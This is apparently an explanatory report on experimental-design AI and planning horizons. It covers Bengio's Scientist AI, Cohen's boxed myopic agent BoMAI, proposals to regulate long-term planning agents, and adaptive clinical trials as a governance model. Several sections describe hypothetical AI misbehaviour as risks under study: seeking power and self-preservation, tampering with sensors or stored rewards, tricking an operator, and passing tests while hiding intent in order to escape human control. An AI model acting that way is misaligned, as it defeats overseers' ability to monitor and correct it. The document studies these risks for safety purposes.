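These researchers worry mainly about AI systems far more capable than the design networks described so far. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a capable agent is likely to seek self-preservation and power because both are useful for almost any goal. They list a short planning horizon among the ways to make agents safer, along with narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and a second AI that checks what the first one does. But they would prefer not to build such agents at all, and instead propose a *Scientist AI*, which explains data and answers questions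 with probabilities but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea.

### The Scientist AI's experiment generator

A Scientist AI would maintain a posterior over theories, so it could predict the result of an experiment under each theory. In principle that is enough to calculate any experiment's EIG, but there are too many possible experiments to score them all. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training two more networks. One of them learns to estimate information gain from simulated experiments:

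1. Propose an experiment $\xi$, using an exploratory version of the experiment generator.
2. Draw a relevant theory $\theta$ from the posterior.
3. Draw a result $y$, assuming that the theory is correct and that someone runs the experiment.
4. Calculate $\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}{p(y\mid\xi)}$ and train the network to predict this number from the description of the experiment alone.

The logarithm measures how much better the chosen theory predicted the result than all the theories did on average. Its expected value is the EIG, so a network trained to predict the logarithm with the least squared error learns to output the EIG. For the earlier test that singles out one of eight hypotheses, that output would be 0.54 bits.

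The other network, the generator, is a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), which builds an object piece by piece, such as a molecule atom by atom or an experiment setting by setting. Training adjusts the choices at each step until the network produces each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. If the score is the estimated EIG, an experiment with a score of 1 bit comes up twice as often as one with a score of half a bit. The generator therefore produces a variety of good experiments instead of always the same one. People run or simulate these experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

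The score covers only one experiment at a time. The GFlowNet takes many steps, but they all describe the same experiment, and it is not rewarded for making a later one more informative. In the earlier destructive-test example, the generator would run that test first 51% of the time and gain 1.44 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for greedy choice and 1.91 for the best plan. The improvement over greedy choice comes from randomness, not foresight. The horizon also depends on what counts as one experiment. If a description could list ten experiments to run in order, the same training would produce static plans for ten.

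Bengio and colleagues want another instance of the Scientist AI to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions the need for this screening if the Scientist AI is already trustworthy. But expected information gain (EIG) has no term for harm, so even a perfectly honest generator could suggest a dangerous experiment.

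### Predictable worlds and tampered data

Bengio and colleagues warn against rewarding an AI for the accuracy of its predictions over the long term, because it could score well by making the world more predictable. For example, an AI that forecasts electricity use and also advises on prices could improve its future scores by recommending prices that keep demand flat. An AI scored only on how well it explains existing data can't gain this way, because its advice doesn't change data already collected.

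A short horizon does not rule out this kind of influence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. The player can be sure of being right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. This can happen with a single prediction, as long as the player is rewarded for being right and can influence the result.

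The 2025 paper also warns that an AI choosing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. If it were scored on how much its own uncertainty fell, it could do well by making a sensor produce clear but false readings. This too could happen within a single experiment. The paper proposes excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the AI reason about a hypothetical world that doesn't contain its own computations, where plans cannot include changing its own code. The first measure works only if someone can recognise tampering in the description of an experiment. The second can fail if the hypothetical world contradicts what the AI knows, because if the AI gives that world a probability of zero, any answer about it is equally valid. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second instance of the AI to judge whether releasing an answer could cause harm.

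### LawZero's work in 2026

LawZero's more recent papers focus on prediction. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that the training signal "must be myopic", meaning it should reward only an accurate answer to the current question, given the existing data. The underlying principle, which they call *consequence invariance*, is that training must never use information about what a prediction causes.

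If two theories explain all past observations equally well, the newer system averages over both and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. The 2025 generator was built to find such experiments. The two can still work together, because calculating expected information gain (EIG) takes only probabilities, which the newer system can supply. A person or a separate program would then have to choose the experiments.

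*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal safety argument for a predictor that has no memory between questions. Each training run uses a fixed set of data, so training never rewards attempts to manipulate future data. Developers may add new observations only for a later run, and they must not choose between trained versions by how well each performed after release. A laboratory that kept whichever version had produced the best experimental campaigns would be selecting for long-term success, even if it had trained every version on single experiments.

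The main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is simple algebra. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and the paper offers arguments for this but no measurements.

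The theorem doesn't cover agents that use the predictor as a component. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the total risk from a long series of answers stays within an acceptable limit, because the proposed safeguard checks each answer separately. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by some threshold or more. If the threshold is 0.05 and each of 100 answers adds just under that amount, together they raise the log-odds by almost 5, which turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into one of about 1.5%.

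### Boxed Myopic AI

An AI can plan several steps ahead and still ignore everything beyond a fixed point. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical design of this kind, *Boxed Myopic AI* (BoMAI). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens.

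The safety argument has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Power in the outside world is therefore no use to BoMAI.

BoMAI could spend an episode designing an experiment. The operator would then leave, run it and type in the results during the next episode. BoMAI remembers earlier episodes, so its knowledge would grow over the campaign, but it would have no incentive to make later episodes go better. But the operator has to reward the proposal before running the experiment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives BoMAI an incentive to be convincing, and that being correct helps only if the operator can tell whether a proposal is correct. They regard this as a failure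 that people could discover and fix.

BoMAI also learns from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to the expected information gain about the world and the mentor's behaviour, capped at 1. If the constant of proportionality is 0.5 per nat and the expected gain is 0.4 nats, the probability is 20%. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided its initial hypotheses include the truth.

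Step 3 has a gap because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might come to believe that its goal is to maximise the stored number. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes that number. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues give a lower prior probability to models of the world that use more memory during an episode. They assume that any accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs extra memory. If each extra memory cell halves a model's prior probability, ten extra cells make it 1,024 times less likely. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will very likely eventually use only harmless models.

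The proof does not cover BoMAI's behavior before that point. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up, gives only informal reasons for expecting BoMAI to be safe early on and describes the algorithm as impractical. BoMAI remains a theoretical design, although researchers have since tested short horizons in real training, for example with a method called MONA. The room also limits what the AI can be used for. Michael Cohen said in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that a boxed AI could not interact with the economy at high frequency. It would be unsuitable for a task like the electric motor experiment, where a trained policy chooses each design in microseconds.

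### Regulating long-term planning agents

Companies have little commercial reason to accept such restrictions, so some researchers want to make them law. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on *long-term planning agents*, which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. If such an agent maximises reward and people might one day withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove human control.

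Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal this danger. A capable agent that recognises a test can behave well until it passes, and a test that offers a real chance to escape human control would be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggests using the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability and exempting systems that only imitate people. He accepts that such a law would also block some harmless systems, and he would relax it once researchers know how to make long-term planning agents safe.

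A DAD policy arguably fits the definition, because it is trained to favour designs that yield more information over the whole campaign. But a network that can only place sensors is nowhere near capable enough to escape human control, so the prohibition would not apply to it, though it could apply to a general-purpose AI that runs a laboratory for months. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Under that proposal, a greedy system that ran hundreds of experiments without supervision might also need regulation.

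### Does science need agents?

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that biomedical research needs AI systems that can reason over days to months, because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more generally that agents have an economic advantage, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow, and that they learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

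Critics of the Scientist AI also argue that an AI that isn't allowed to act will fall behind those that are. They point out that when two quantities rise and fall together, observation alone often can't show which one affects the other, but an experimenter can find out by changing one and watching the other.

The argument about causes shows that someone has to intervene, but a person can do that. The 2025 generator looks only one experiment ahead, yet it chooses which data to collect and suggests interventions for people to carry out. People can also supply the foresight it lacks, for example by noticing that a test would destroy the only sample. Zitnik's own proposal has scientists choose the experiments, while the AI reviews hypotheses as results come in and records which hypothesis led to each result.

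Running more experiments instead of planning them is less practical in a field like Zitnik's, where a wasted experiment costs far more than a few extra hours of computation.

The economic argument is harder to answer. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, describes the main practical objection to the Scientist AI as "the world wants agents". According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Even if Bengio is right, he gives up part of the original case, because the agent could plan far ahead even though its predictor was trained only to answer the current question.

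### Building a campaign one query at a time

A user can turn a short-sighted AI into a continuing experimenter by repeatedly asking it for an experiment, running the experiment and adding the result to the next question. The 2025 paper acknowledges that feeding outputs and new observations back into the Scientist AI in this way would make it an agent.

How far ahead that agent plans depends on what the script requests. If the script requests only the most informative next experiment, the agent is doing ordinary greedy design, even if the campaign lasts for years. A slightly more elaborate script can reach a planning horizon of 2 using only estimates about single experiments. Suppose there are ten designs with two possible results each. The script requests the EIG of each design now and after each of the 20 possible outcomes, for a total of 210 estimates, and combines them with the Bellman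 recursion.

LawZero proposes keeping any planning in separate code that people can inspect. This works well for the script above, because anyone who reads it can see what it maximises, how far ahead it plans and that it has no option to extend the campaign.

Inspection is less useful if the script just has the predictor forecast what an expert with thirty experiments left would do next, because the planning then happens inside the predictor's model of the expert. A real scientist might protect the laboratory's funding, so an accurate prediction could include actions that do so, even if the predictor itself has no goal of keeping the laboratory open. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of such a predictor should not answer questions about how agents would behave.

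*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues require the filter to be at least as capable as the AI it protects, but then it is unclear why anyone would use the less trustworthy AI instead of the filter. They also say that technical measures are not enough to prevent people from misusing a Scientist AI or turning it into an agent, and they call for legislation and international treaties.

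## The case for governing long campaigns: adaptive clinical trials

Another approach is to accept a long planning horizon and govern the plan. People write the rules before the campaign starts, test them on simulated data, and give someone other than the planner the power to intervene. Medicine has worked this way for decades. An *adaptive trial* can run for years and shift patients between treatments as results come in, but the company paying for it can't secretly change the rules partway through.

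### How an adaptive trial works

In *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from the trial's own patients. "Prospectively" means that the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) specifies the details of these modifications before anyone compares the treatment groups, and nearly always before the first patient enrols.

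1. The sponsor writes a *protocol*, which states the outcome measure, the changes that the trial may make and the results that would trigger each one.
2. Statisticians simulate the trial thousands of times to find out how often it would approve a useless drug or miss a good one.
3. During the trial, an independent *data monitoring committee* sees the results by treatment group. The sponsor and the doctors who enrol patients normally don't.
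4. Any other change requires a written amendment to the protocol, which regulators and an ethics committee can examine.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give an example of a problem the second step can catch. They simulated 10,000 trials of two treatments that both work 30% of the time, so any significant difference was a false positive. A standard test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives in 5.2% of trials when patients had equal chances of either treatment, and in 6.6% when a form of Thompson sampling assigned them. A statistician who knows this can tighten the test before anyone enrols.

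The third step matters because doctors who know which treatment is ahead may enrol different patients or treat them differently. The adaptations themselves can also reveal results. In an example that *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* takes from the agency, if an interim analysis shows that the trial needs more patients, hospitals could be told only that enrolment is still open, not the new target. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, the final 2019 guidance accepts that the committee's recommendations may depart from the algorithm.

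### I-SPY 2 and the next trial

I-SPY 2 tested drugs given before surgery to patients with high-risk early breast cancer. The outcome was whether any invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. Three tumour markers divided the patients into eight subtypes. One patient in five received the standard treatment, and a computer program assigned the others, favouring drugs that were doing well in the patient's subtype. *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor* explains that the program updated its probabilities from surgery results and from MRI scans at weeks 3 and 12.

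The rule for promoting a drug looked beyond I-SPY 2 itself. A drug "graduated" if it had at least an 85% chance of beating the standard treatment in an imaginary later trial of 300 patients, half on each treatment. *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* adds that the drug had to reach this level in at least one of ten predefined groups of patients. The chance is a *predictive probability*, which averages over what the response rates might be:

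$$\text{predictive probability}=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid h)}\big[\Pr(\text{later trial succeeds}\mid\theta)\big]$$

Suppose 30% of patients respond to the standard treatment, and the later trial succeeds if the new drug is significantly better at the usual one-sided 2.5% level. With 150 patients on each treatment, the trial has a 95% chance of success if the drug's true response rate is 50%, a 45% chance if it is 40%, and a 2.5% chance if the drug is no better than the standard. If the results so far give these three possibilities probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the predictive probability is 81%. The drug doesn't graduate, even though it is 90% likely to be better than the standard. If further patients shift the probabilities to 90%, 5% and 5%, the predictive probability rises to 88% and the drug graduates.

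This rule is far-sighted because it scores a result by what it implies about a later experiment. But the program that calculated it could only assign patients to treatments. It couldn't start the later trial or influence the result.

The designers also settled awkward questions in advance. Patients who switched treatment or withdrew counted as non-responders, according to *Safety and efficacy of HSP90 inhibitor ganetespib for neoadjuvant treatment*. When enrolment for a drug closed, the organisers kept this confidential until everyone already on it had had surgery, because some of those patients might otherwise have switched and made the drug look worse. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, an account by one of the trial's designers, explains that a graduation counted as a false positive only if no patients in the successful group would benefit. This definition was open to public criticism,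 but it is lenient because a drug could graduate for a group in which only some subtypes benefit.

The designer describes I-SPY 2 as potentially never-ending, because new drugs could keep replacing old ones, but it ended in 2022 and its successor has a different structure. Some subtypes already had response rates of 60–70%, so researchers also wanted drugs that were equally effective and less toxic. They reconfigured the trial for that purpose, according to *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*. People, not the program that assigned patients, made this change of goal.

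### Adding and dropping treatments

Other trials add or drop treatments without favouring the leading one. STAMPEDE compared several additions to standard hormone therapy for prostate cancer against one shared control group, with interim analyses planned to drop those doing badly. Its organisers also considered adding a drug that became available after the trial began. Villar and colleagues describe this as an unplanned amendment because the protocol did not provide for it.

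RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, began in March 2020. Its organisers added the drug tocilizumab in April. In June the monitoring committee advised them to look at the results for hydroxychloroquine, and they closed that arm because the drug had shown no benefit. The same month they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%. The trial took about three months to reach this answer, so outside supervision doesn't have to make a trial slow by medical standards.

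A written rule also matters when results look promising but miss the required threshold. PREVAIL II tested the antibody treatment ZMapp during the West African Ebola epidemic. According to the FDA, after every two patients statisticians updated the probability that ZMapp reduced deaths, but they could not act on it until each group had 12 patients. Eight of 36 patients died with ZMapp and 13 of 35 without it. The probability that ZMapp helped was 91.2%, below the 97.5% that the protocol required. The epidemic was ending, so there were no more patients to enrol, and the investigators reported that the treatment had not met the threshold.

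### One control patient

A plan fixed in advance and followed faithfully can still produce a poor experiment. In a trial published in 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns with severe breathing failure. They expected it to work and wanted few babies to go without it, so they used a rule called *randomised play-the-winner*.

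The trial assigned each baby's treatment as if by drawing a ball at random from an urn, which started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. After each draw, the ball went back. If the baby survived, the experimenter added a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby died, a ball for the other one. The first baby received ECMO and survived, which left two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second received conventional treatment and died, which raised the number of ECMO balls to three. The next ten babies all received ECMO and survived, so the final result was 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and one death out of one on conventional treatment.

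Many doctors didn't find this convincing. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die, it would have been the control baby one time in 12, even before allowing for the unusual allocation. The lack of controls wasn't especially bad luck. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails, this urn assigns at most one of 12 patients to conventional treatment 32% of the time. A simulation would have revealed this beforehand if someone had used it to count the controls as well as the surviving babies.

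In a later British trial, published in 1996, 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 in the control group. ECMO did work, but the 1985 trial had protected its own patients so well that doctors needed later trials to show it.

### What far-sighted allocation gains and loses

Villar and colleagues measured this trade-off with the Gittins index, which gives the optimal rule for independent arms with discounted rewards. A treatment's index is the success rate at which a known alternative would be an equally good choice. If each patient counts 1% less than the one before, an untested treatment has an index of 0.87, although its expected success rate is only 0.5. The 0.37 difference is the value of learning, because the planner can give a treatment that works well to many later patients and abandon one that doesn't.

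For a trial with a known number of patients, a treatment's *Whittle index* depends on how many are left. The index of an untested treatment is 0.86 with 80 patients to go, 0.81 with 40, and 0.5 for the last patient, when the rule becomes greedy. Suppose one treatment has had one success and two failures, and another has had five successes and five failures. The rule picks the less tested treatment, despite its worse record, when 80 patients are left, but picks the other by a small margin when 40 are left.

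They then simulated a trial of 148 patients in which the standard treatment works 30% of the time and the new one 50%. *Power* is the probability that the trial detects this difference.

| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50.1% | 59.2 | 80.9% |
| Thompson sampling (damped) | 68.5% | 64.9 | 79.5% |
| Greedy | 78.2% | 67.8 | 22.8% |
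| Gittins index | 86.2% | 70.2 | 36.4% |
| Whittle index | 87.8% | 70.7 | 28.2% |

The Gittins rule successfully treats 11 more patients than equal randomisation, and only four fewer than if everyone had received the better treatment. It also beats greedy choice on both measures. The greedy rule stops using the better treatment in 17% of trials, compared with 0.35% for the Gittins rule. But the Gittins rule gives the standard treatment to only 19 patients on average, too few for a reliable comparison. It also tends to stop using a treatment after a run of bad luck, so there are no later results to correct the low estimate. On average, the standard treatment appears to work 23% of the time instead of 30%, which exaggerates the benefit of the new one by about a third.

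Whether the 11 extra successes are worth the lost power depends on how many later patients the result will affect. If later patients get the new treatment only when the trial detects its advantage, equal randomisation makes this 44.5 percentage points more likely, and each later patient then has a 20-point better chance of success. This makes up for the 11 successes after about 124 later patients, which is very few for a common disease. The Gittins rule has a long planning horizon, but its objective counts only the patients in the trial and assigns no value to evidence that would convince others. In a very rare disease there may be few later patients, and a trial may have little power anyway. In a simulated trial of 80 patients and four treatments, equal randomisation had a power of only 30%, and the Whittle rule raised the number of successes from 36 to 43.

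In trials with several new treatments, reserving a fixed share of patients for the control recovers the power that the Gittins rule loses. In simulations with 423 patients, three new treatments and a control, equal randomisation gave 148 successes and a power of 81%, while the Gittins rule gave 198 successes and a power of 43%. Villar and colleagues then assigned every fourth patient to the control and used the Gittins rule to choose among the new treatments for the rest. This gave 182 successes and a power of 92.5%. I-SPY 2's fixed control share of 20% protects power in the same way.

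### The rules in 2026

The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs was still in force in September 2026, when the agency's website listed it as final. The guidance is not legally binding, and sponsors may use other methods that satisfy the law. But the FDA decides whether to approve their drugs, so sponsors have a strong reason to follow it.

A common international standard is still in preparation. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared guidelines for drug regulators, endorsed a draft guideline, E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). FDA's version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labeled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's report on the June 2026 ICH meeting, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, lists only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. That August, the European Medicines Agency's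 page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still carried a request for comments. The draft covers planned adaptations but not unplanned ones, such as amendments that a monitoring committee proposes (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*). Drug companies have objected that it calls for more thorough justification of an adaptive design than of an ordinary one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

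FDA also published draft guidance in January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the statistician Yuan Ji summarises what FDA asks of sponsors: explicit criteria for success, a justified prior, error rates evaluated in advance, and computation that reviewers can inspect. An AI that plans experiments with a Bayesian model could in principle meet the same four demands.

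### Which safeguards would work for an AI planner

Fixing the rules and simulating them is the adaptive-trial practice that carries over best to long campaigns. A DAD network's weights stay fixed during the campaign, so people can test the exact policy they will use. The network that chose 30 designs in 0.05 seconds could choose the designs for 10,000 simulated campaigns in about eight minutes, plus the time needed to simulate the results. The greedy method in the same comparison took two and a half hours per campaign, so 10,000 campaigns would take almost three years on one machine. In this respect, the long-horizon policy is easier to govern than the greedy one. Step-DAD's retraining would count as a planned adaptation if the protocol specified when and how to retrain, but the simulations would have to include the retraining.

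These tests are only as good as the simulator. In a two-arm trial, the main unknowns are two success rates, and statisticians can try every plausible combination. A laboratory can depart from its planner's expectations in many more ways. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a capable agent might recognise the simulation as a test. A general-purpose AI might do this, though a network that only places sensors can't meaningfully do so.

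A laboratory could also adapt the idea of a reserved control group by setting aside a fixed share of its experiments, say one in five, and letting an outside rule choose them. People could then check the planner's conclusions against data it didn't select. This would take up to a fifth of the budget, but a similar reserve would have prevented the main weakness of the ECMO trial.

Monitoring committees depend on a slow pace. In I-SPY 2, months passed between a patient's assignment and her surgery, so people had time to review and discuss the results. A policy that picks the next voltage for an electric motor in 24 microseconds leaves no time for that. A committee could still review the campaign at fixed points, but each review would cover thousands of decisions. The secrecy rules don't transfer directly either, because the planner has to use the results to choose the next experiment. The assignment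 program in trials like I-SPY 2 also receives the results, but the trial is protected because the program can't change its own thresholds.

The most important difference may be that a trial permits only a few actions, such as assigning the next patient to one of five treatments, so its protocol can describe them all. No protocol could list everything an AI might do if it can write code, order supplies and email suppliers. Restricting the AI to a list of experiments would restore this safeguard, but it would also remove some of the inventiveness that a laboratory might want from the AI.

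Trials also need an outcome measure that everyone accepts beforehand. I-SPY 2 could count complete responses at surgery, and its results helped to establish that these predict survival without recurrence. In exploratory science, researchers often discover halfway through that they have been measuring the wrong thing. Each such discovery would require a protocol amendment, and weekly amendments would leave little of the protocol fixed.

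The precedent is also narrower than decades of experience might suggest. Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no real trial had yet used the optimal bandit solutions they studied. In I-SPY 2, the algorithm made patients more likely to be assigned promising drugs, while people did the long-range planning. Adaptive trials are therefore good evidence that institutions can supervise long campaigns run by simple algorithms, but much weaker evidence that they could supervise a capable planner with goals for the whole campaign.

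Regulators wrote the rules for adaptive trials with sponsors in mind who can have a great deal of money at stake and a motive to select favourable patients or stop a trial at a convenient moment. The rules restrain sponsors largely because a company can't sell a drug without approval. A private laboratory that uses an AI to look for better battery materials can accept the results without anyone's approval, so it would have to adopt the safeguards voluntarily unless a funder, an insurer or a new law required them.

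## How much does planning ahead gain?

Long campaigns take effort to plan and govern, so it matters how much planning improves the results. Planning usually does better than greedy choice in comparisons on a range of test problems. But the methods compared often differ in other ways, especially in how accurately they calculate the posterior, and in several cases that difference seems to matter more than the planning horizon.

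### The measured comparisons

The table gives the total information gained in nats, except in the last three rows. Ranges show lower and upper bounds on the total EIG, because nobody can calculate it exactly for these tasks. The margins are 95% intervals for the results from Guo and colleagues and one standard error for the others.

| Task | Experiments | Greedy | Planned | Greedy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
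| Two hidden sources (Foster and colleagues) | 30 | 8.8–9.1 | 10.9–12.4 | No better than a fixed design |
| Money now or later (Foster and colleagues) | 20 | 4.45–4.54 | 5.02–5.12 | Built for this task |
| Infection rate (Foster and colleagues) | 4 | 2.076 ± 0.034 | 2.113 ± 0.008 | Reasonable, but imprecisely measured |
| Baskets of goods, no budget (Hedman and colleagues) | 10 | 13.3 ± 1.0 | DAD 10.2–11.5, Step-DAD 13.9–14.6 | Strong, but imprecisely measured |
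| Baskets of goods, budget 100 (Guo and colleagues) | Until the budget runs out | 5.26 ± 0.39 | 7.03 ± 0.55 | Same inference as the planner |
| Baskets of goods, budget 150 (Guo and colleagues) | Until the budget runs out | 6.12 ± 0.45 | 7.47 ± 0.55 | Same inference as the planner |
| Tuning and robot tasks, score (Jiang and colleagues) | 20 per input | 0.779 | 0.831 | Same model as the planner |
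| Hard test functions, score (Jiang and colleagues) | 20 per input | 0.555 | 0.635 | Same model, on functions where greedy choice did badly |
| Integrals, median error, lower is better (Jiang and colleagues) | 20 per input | 0.068 | 0.037 | Same model as the planner |

In the "money now or later" task, a person chooses in each question between a sum today and £100 after some delay, and the aim is to learn how strongly the person discounts the future. In the infection task, the experimenter chooses four times at which to count infected individuals. The scores come from *Bayesian optimisation*, the search for the highest value of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning program as a function of its settings. A score of 0.8 means the search covered 80% of the distance between the best starting value and the true maximum.

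For Guo and colleagues and for Jiang and colleagues, the table shows the best of several horizons, which flatters planning a little.

### Better foresight or better inference

The largest gap was in the search for two hidden sources, where DAD gained at least 1.9 nats more information than the greedy method. If this difference were spread evenly over the four unknown coordinates, DAD would leave about 37% less uncertainty in each.

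But the greedy method did no better than 30 locations fixed in advance, and only about half a nat better than random locations. This is suspicious because reacting to results should help a lot in this task. Once the signal gets stronger, the experimenter can take the next readings close to the source. In Hedman and colleagues' version, with one source and ten readings, DAD gained 7.0 nats and a fixed design gained 3.9. A greedy experimenter with an accurate posterior would presumably also move towards a strong signal.

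The posterior is hard to approximate here because the two sources are interchangeable. Any plausible pair of locations is equally plausible with the labels swapped, and a simple approximation can easily miss one of the two versions. Some of the 1.9 nats therefore probably comes from DAD's ability to choose designs without calculating a posterior, though the comparison can't show how much.

The greedy baseline is more convincing in the discounting task because its designers built it for such questions. DAD's lead over it was at least 0.48 nats in 2021. When Hedman and colleagues trained DAD again on the same task, its information gain was only 4.78 to 4.81 nats, which halves the lead. Step-DAD, which retrains the policy after ten of the 20 questions, reached 6.71 nats. Both methods plan for all the remaining questions, so the extra 1.9 nats came from fitting the policy to the answers actually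 received. The original policy must therefore have fallen short of the best plan by several times its lead over greedy choice.

In the infection task, the difference is 0.037 nats with a standard error of 0.035, so it may be due to chance.

When people compared baskets of goods without a budget, greedy choice beat DAD by roughly 2 to 3 nats and came within the margin of error of Step-DAD. Hedman and colleagues attribute DAD's result to its training. They explain that answers pile up at the two ends of the response scale, which creates many mediocre policies that small adjustments can't improve. In a similar ten-question version that Zhao and colleagues ran in 2026, random questions gained 9.1 nats, DAD 11.5, ALINE 13.4 and the reinforcement-learning method of Blau and colleagues 14.3. ALINE's training rule is greedy in effect, while DAD and the method of Blau and colleagues plan ahead. Compared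 with ALINE, the method of Blau and colleagues gained about 1 nat more and DAD almost 2 less.

Guo and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest of those measured in nats, because the greedy and planned versions of COPEx use the same networks and optimiser and differ only in horizon. Considering one further question raised the total by 1.8 nats with a budget of 100 and by 1.35 with a budget of 150. The planned version with a budget of 100 also beat the greedy version with a budget of 150, so on this task planning one step ahead helped more than a 50% larger budget.

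Even here, the quality of the greedy method matters more than the horizon. With a budget of 100, greedy COPEx gained 5.3 nats and an older greedy method gained 2.2. This 3.1-nat difference is larger than the gain from planning. Greedy COPEx appears to choose the most informative question that the remaining budget allows, whatever it costs. A greedy rule that divided information by cost might close part of the gap with planning, but the survey test didn't include one.

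### How far ahead is far enough

Guo and colleagues also varied the horizon in a search for a single source with 30 readings, in which the sensor could move only a short distance each time. The information gained generally rose up to a horizon of 3 or 4 and then levelled off. In the survey, a horizon of 4 gave 6.36 nats with the smaller budget and 6.94 with the larger, both lower than for a horizon of 2. Both drops were within the margin of error, so we can safely conclude only that the extra steps didn't help.

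Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests over longer horizons. BINOCULARS picks each experiment from a batch, and the table gives its average result for different batch sizes. With a batch size of 1, the choice is greedy.

| Batch size | Tuning and robot tasks, score | Hard functions, score | Integrals, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 | 0.555 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.578 | 0.037 |
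| 3 | 0.818 | 0.609 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.815 | 0.616 | not tested |
| 6 | 0.831 | not tested | not tested |
| 8 | 0.806 | not tested | not tested |
| 10 | not tested | 0.626 | 0.055 |
| 12 | not tested | 0.635 | not tested |
| 15 | not tested | 0.632 | not tested |

In each column, a batch of two or three gives about two thirds or more of the largest improvement, and the longest horizon is never the best. These figures are for the version that picks an experiment from the batch at random, weighted by immediate payoff. On the integrals, the version that always picks the one with the highest immediate payoff did best with a batch of ten, so the exact best batch size probably means little.

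Two details make the average gains less impressive. More than half of the improvement on the seven tuning and robot tasks comes from one task, where the score rose from 0.74 to 0.94. Jiang and colleagues also chose the nine hard functions from a set of 31 because greedy choice had done badly on them. This is a sensible way to study where planning helps, but it exaggerates how much planning would help on a function picked at random.

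The planner with a batch of 12 also started out behind greedy choice on the hard functions, but it caught up after about a fifth of the campaign and finished well ahead.

How many steps ahead it is enough to plan depends on how soon the information from a test improves later choices. *Active search* is a clear example. The experimenter has a fixed number of tests and wants to find as many members of a valuable class as possible, such as compounds that are active against a disease.

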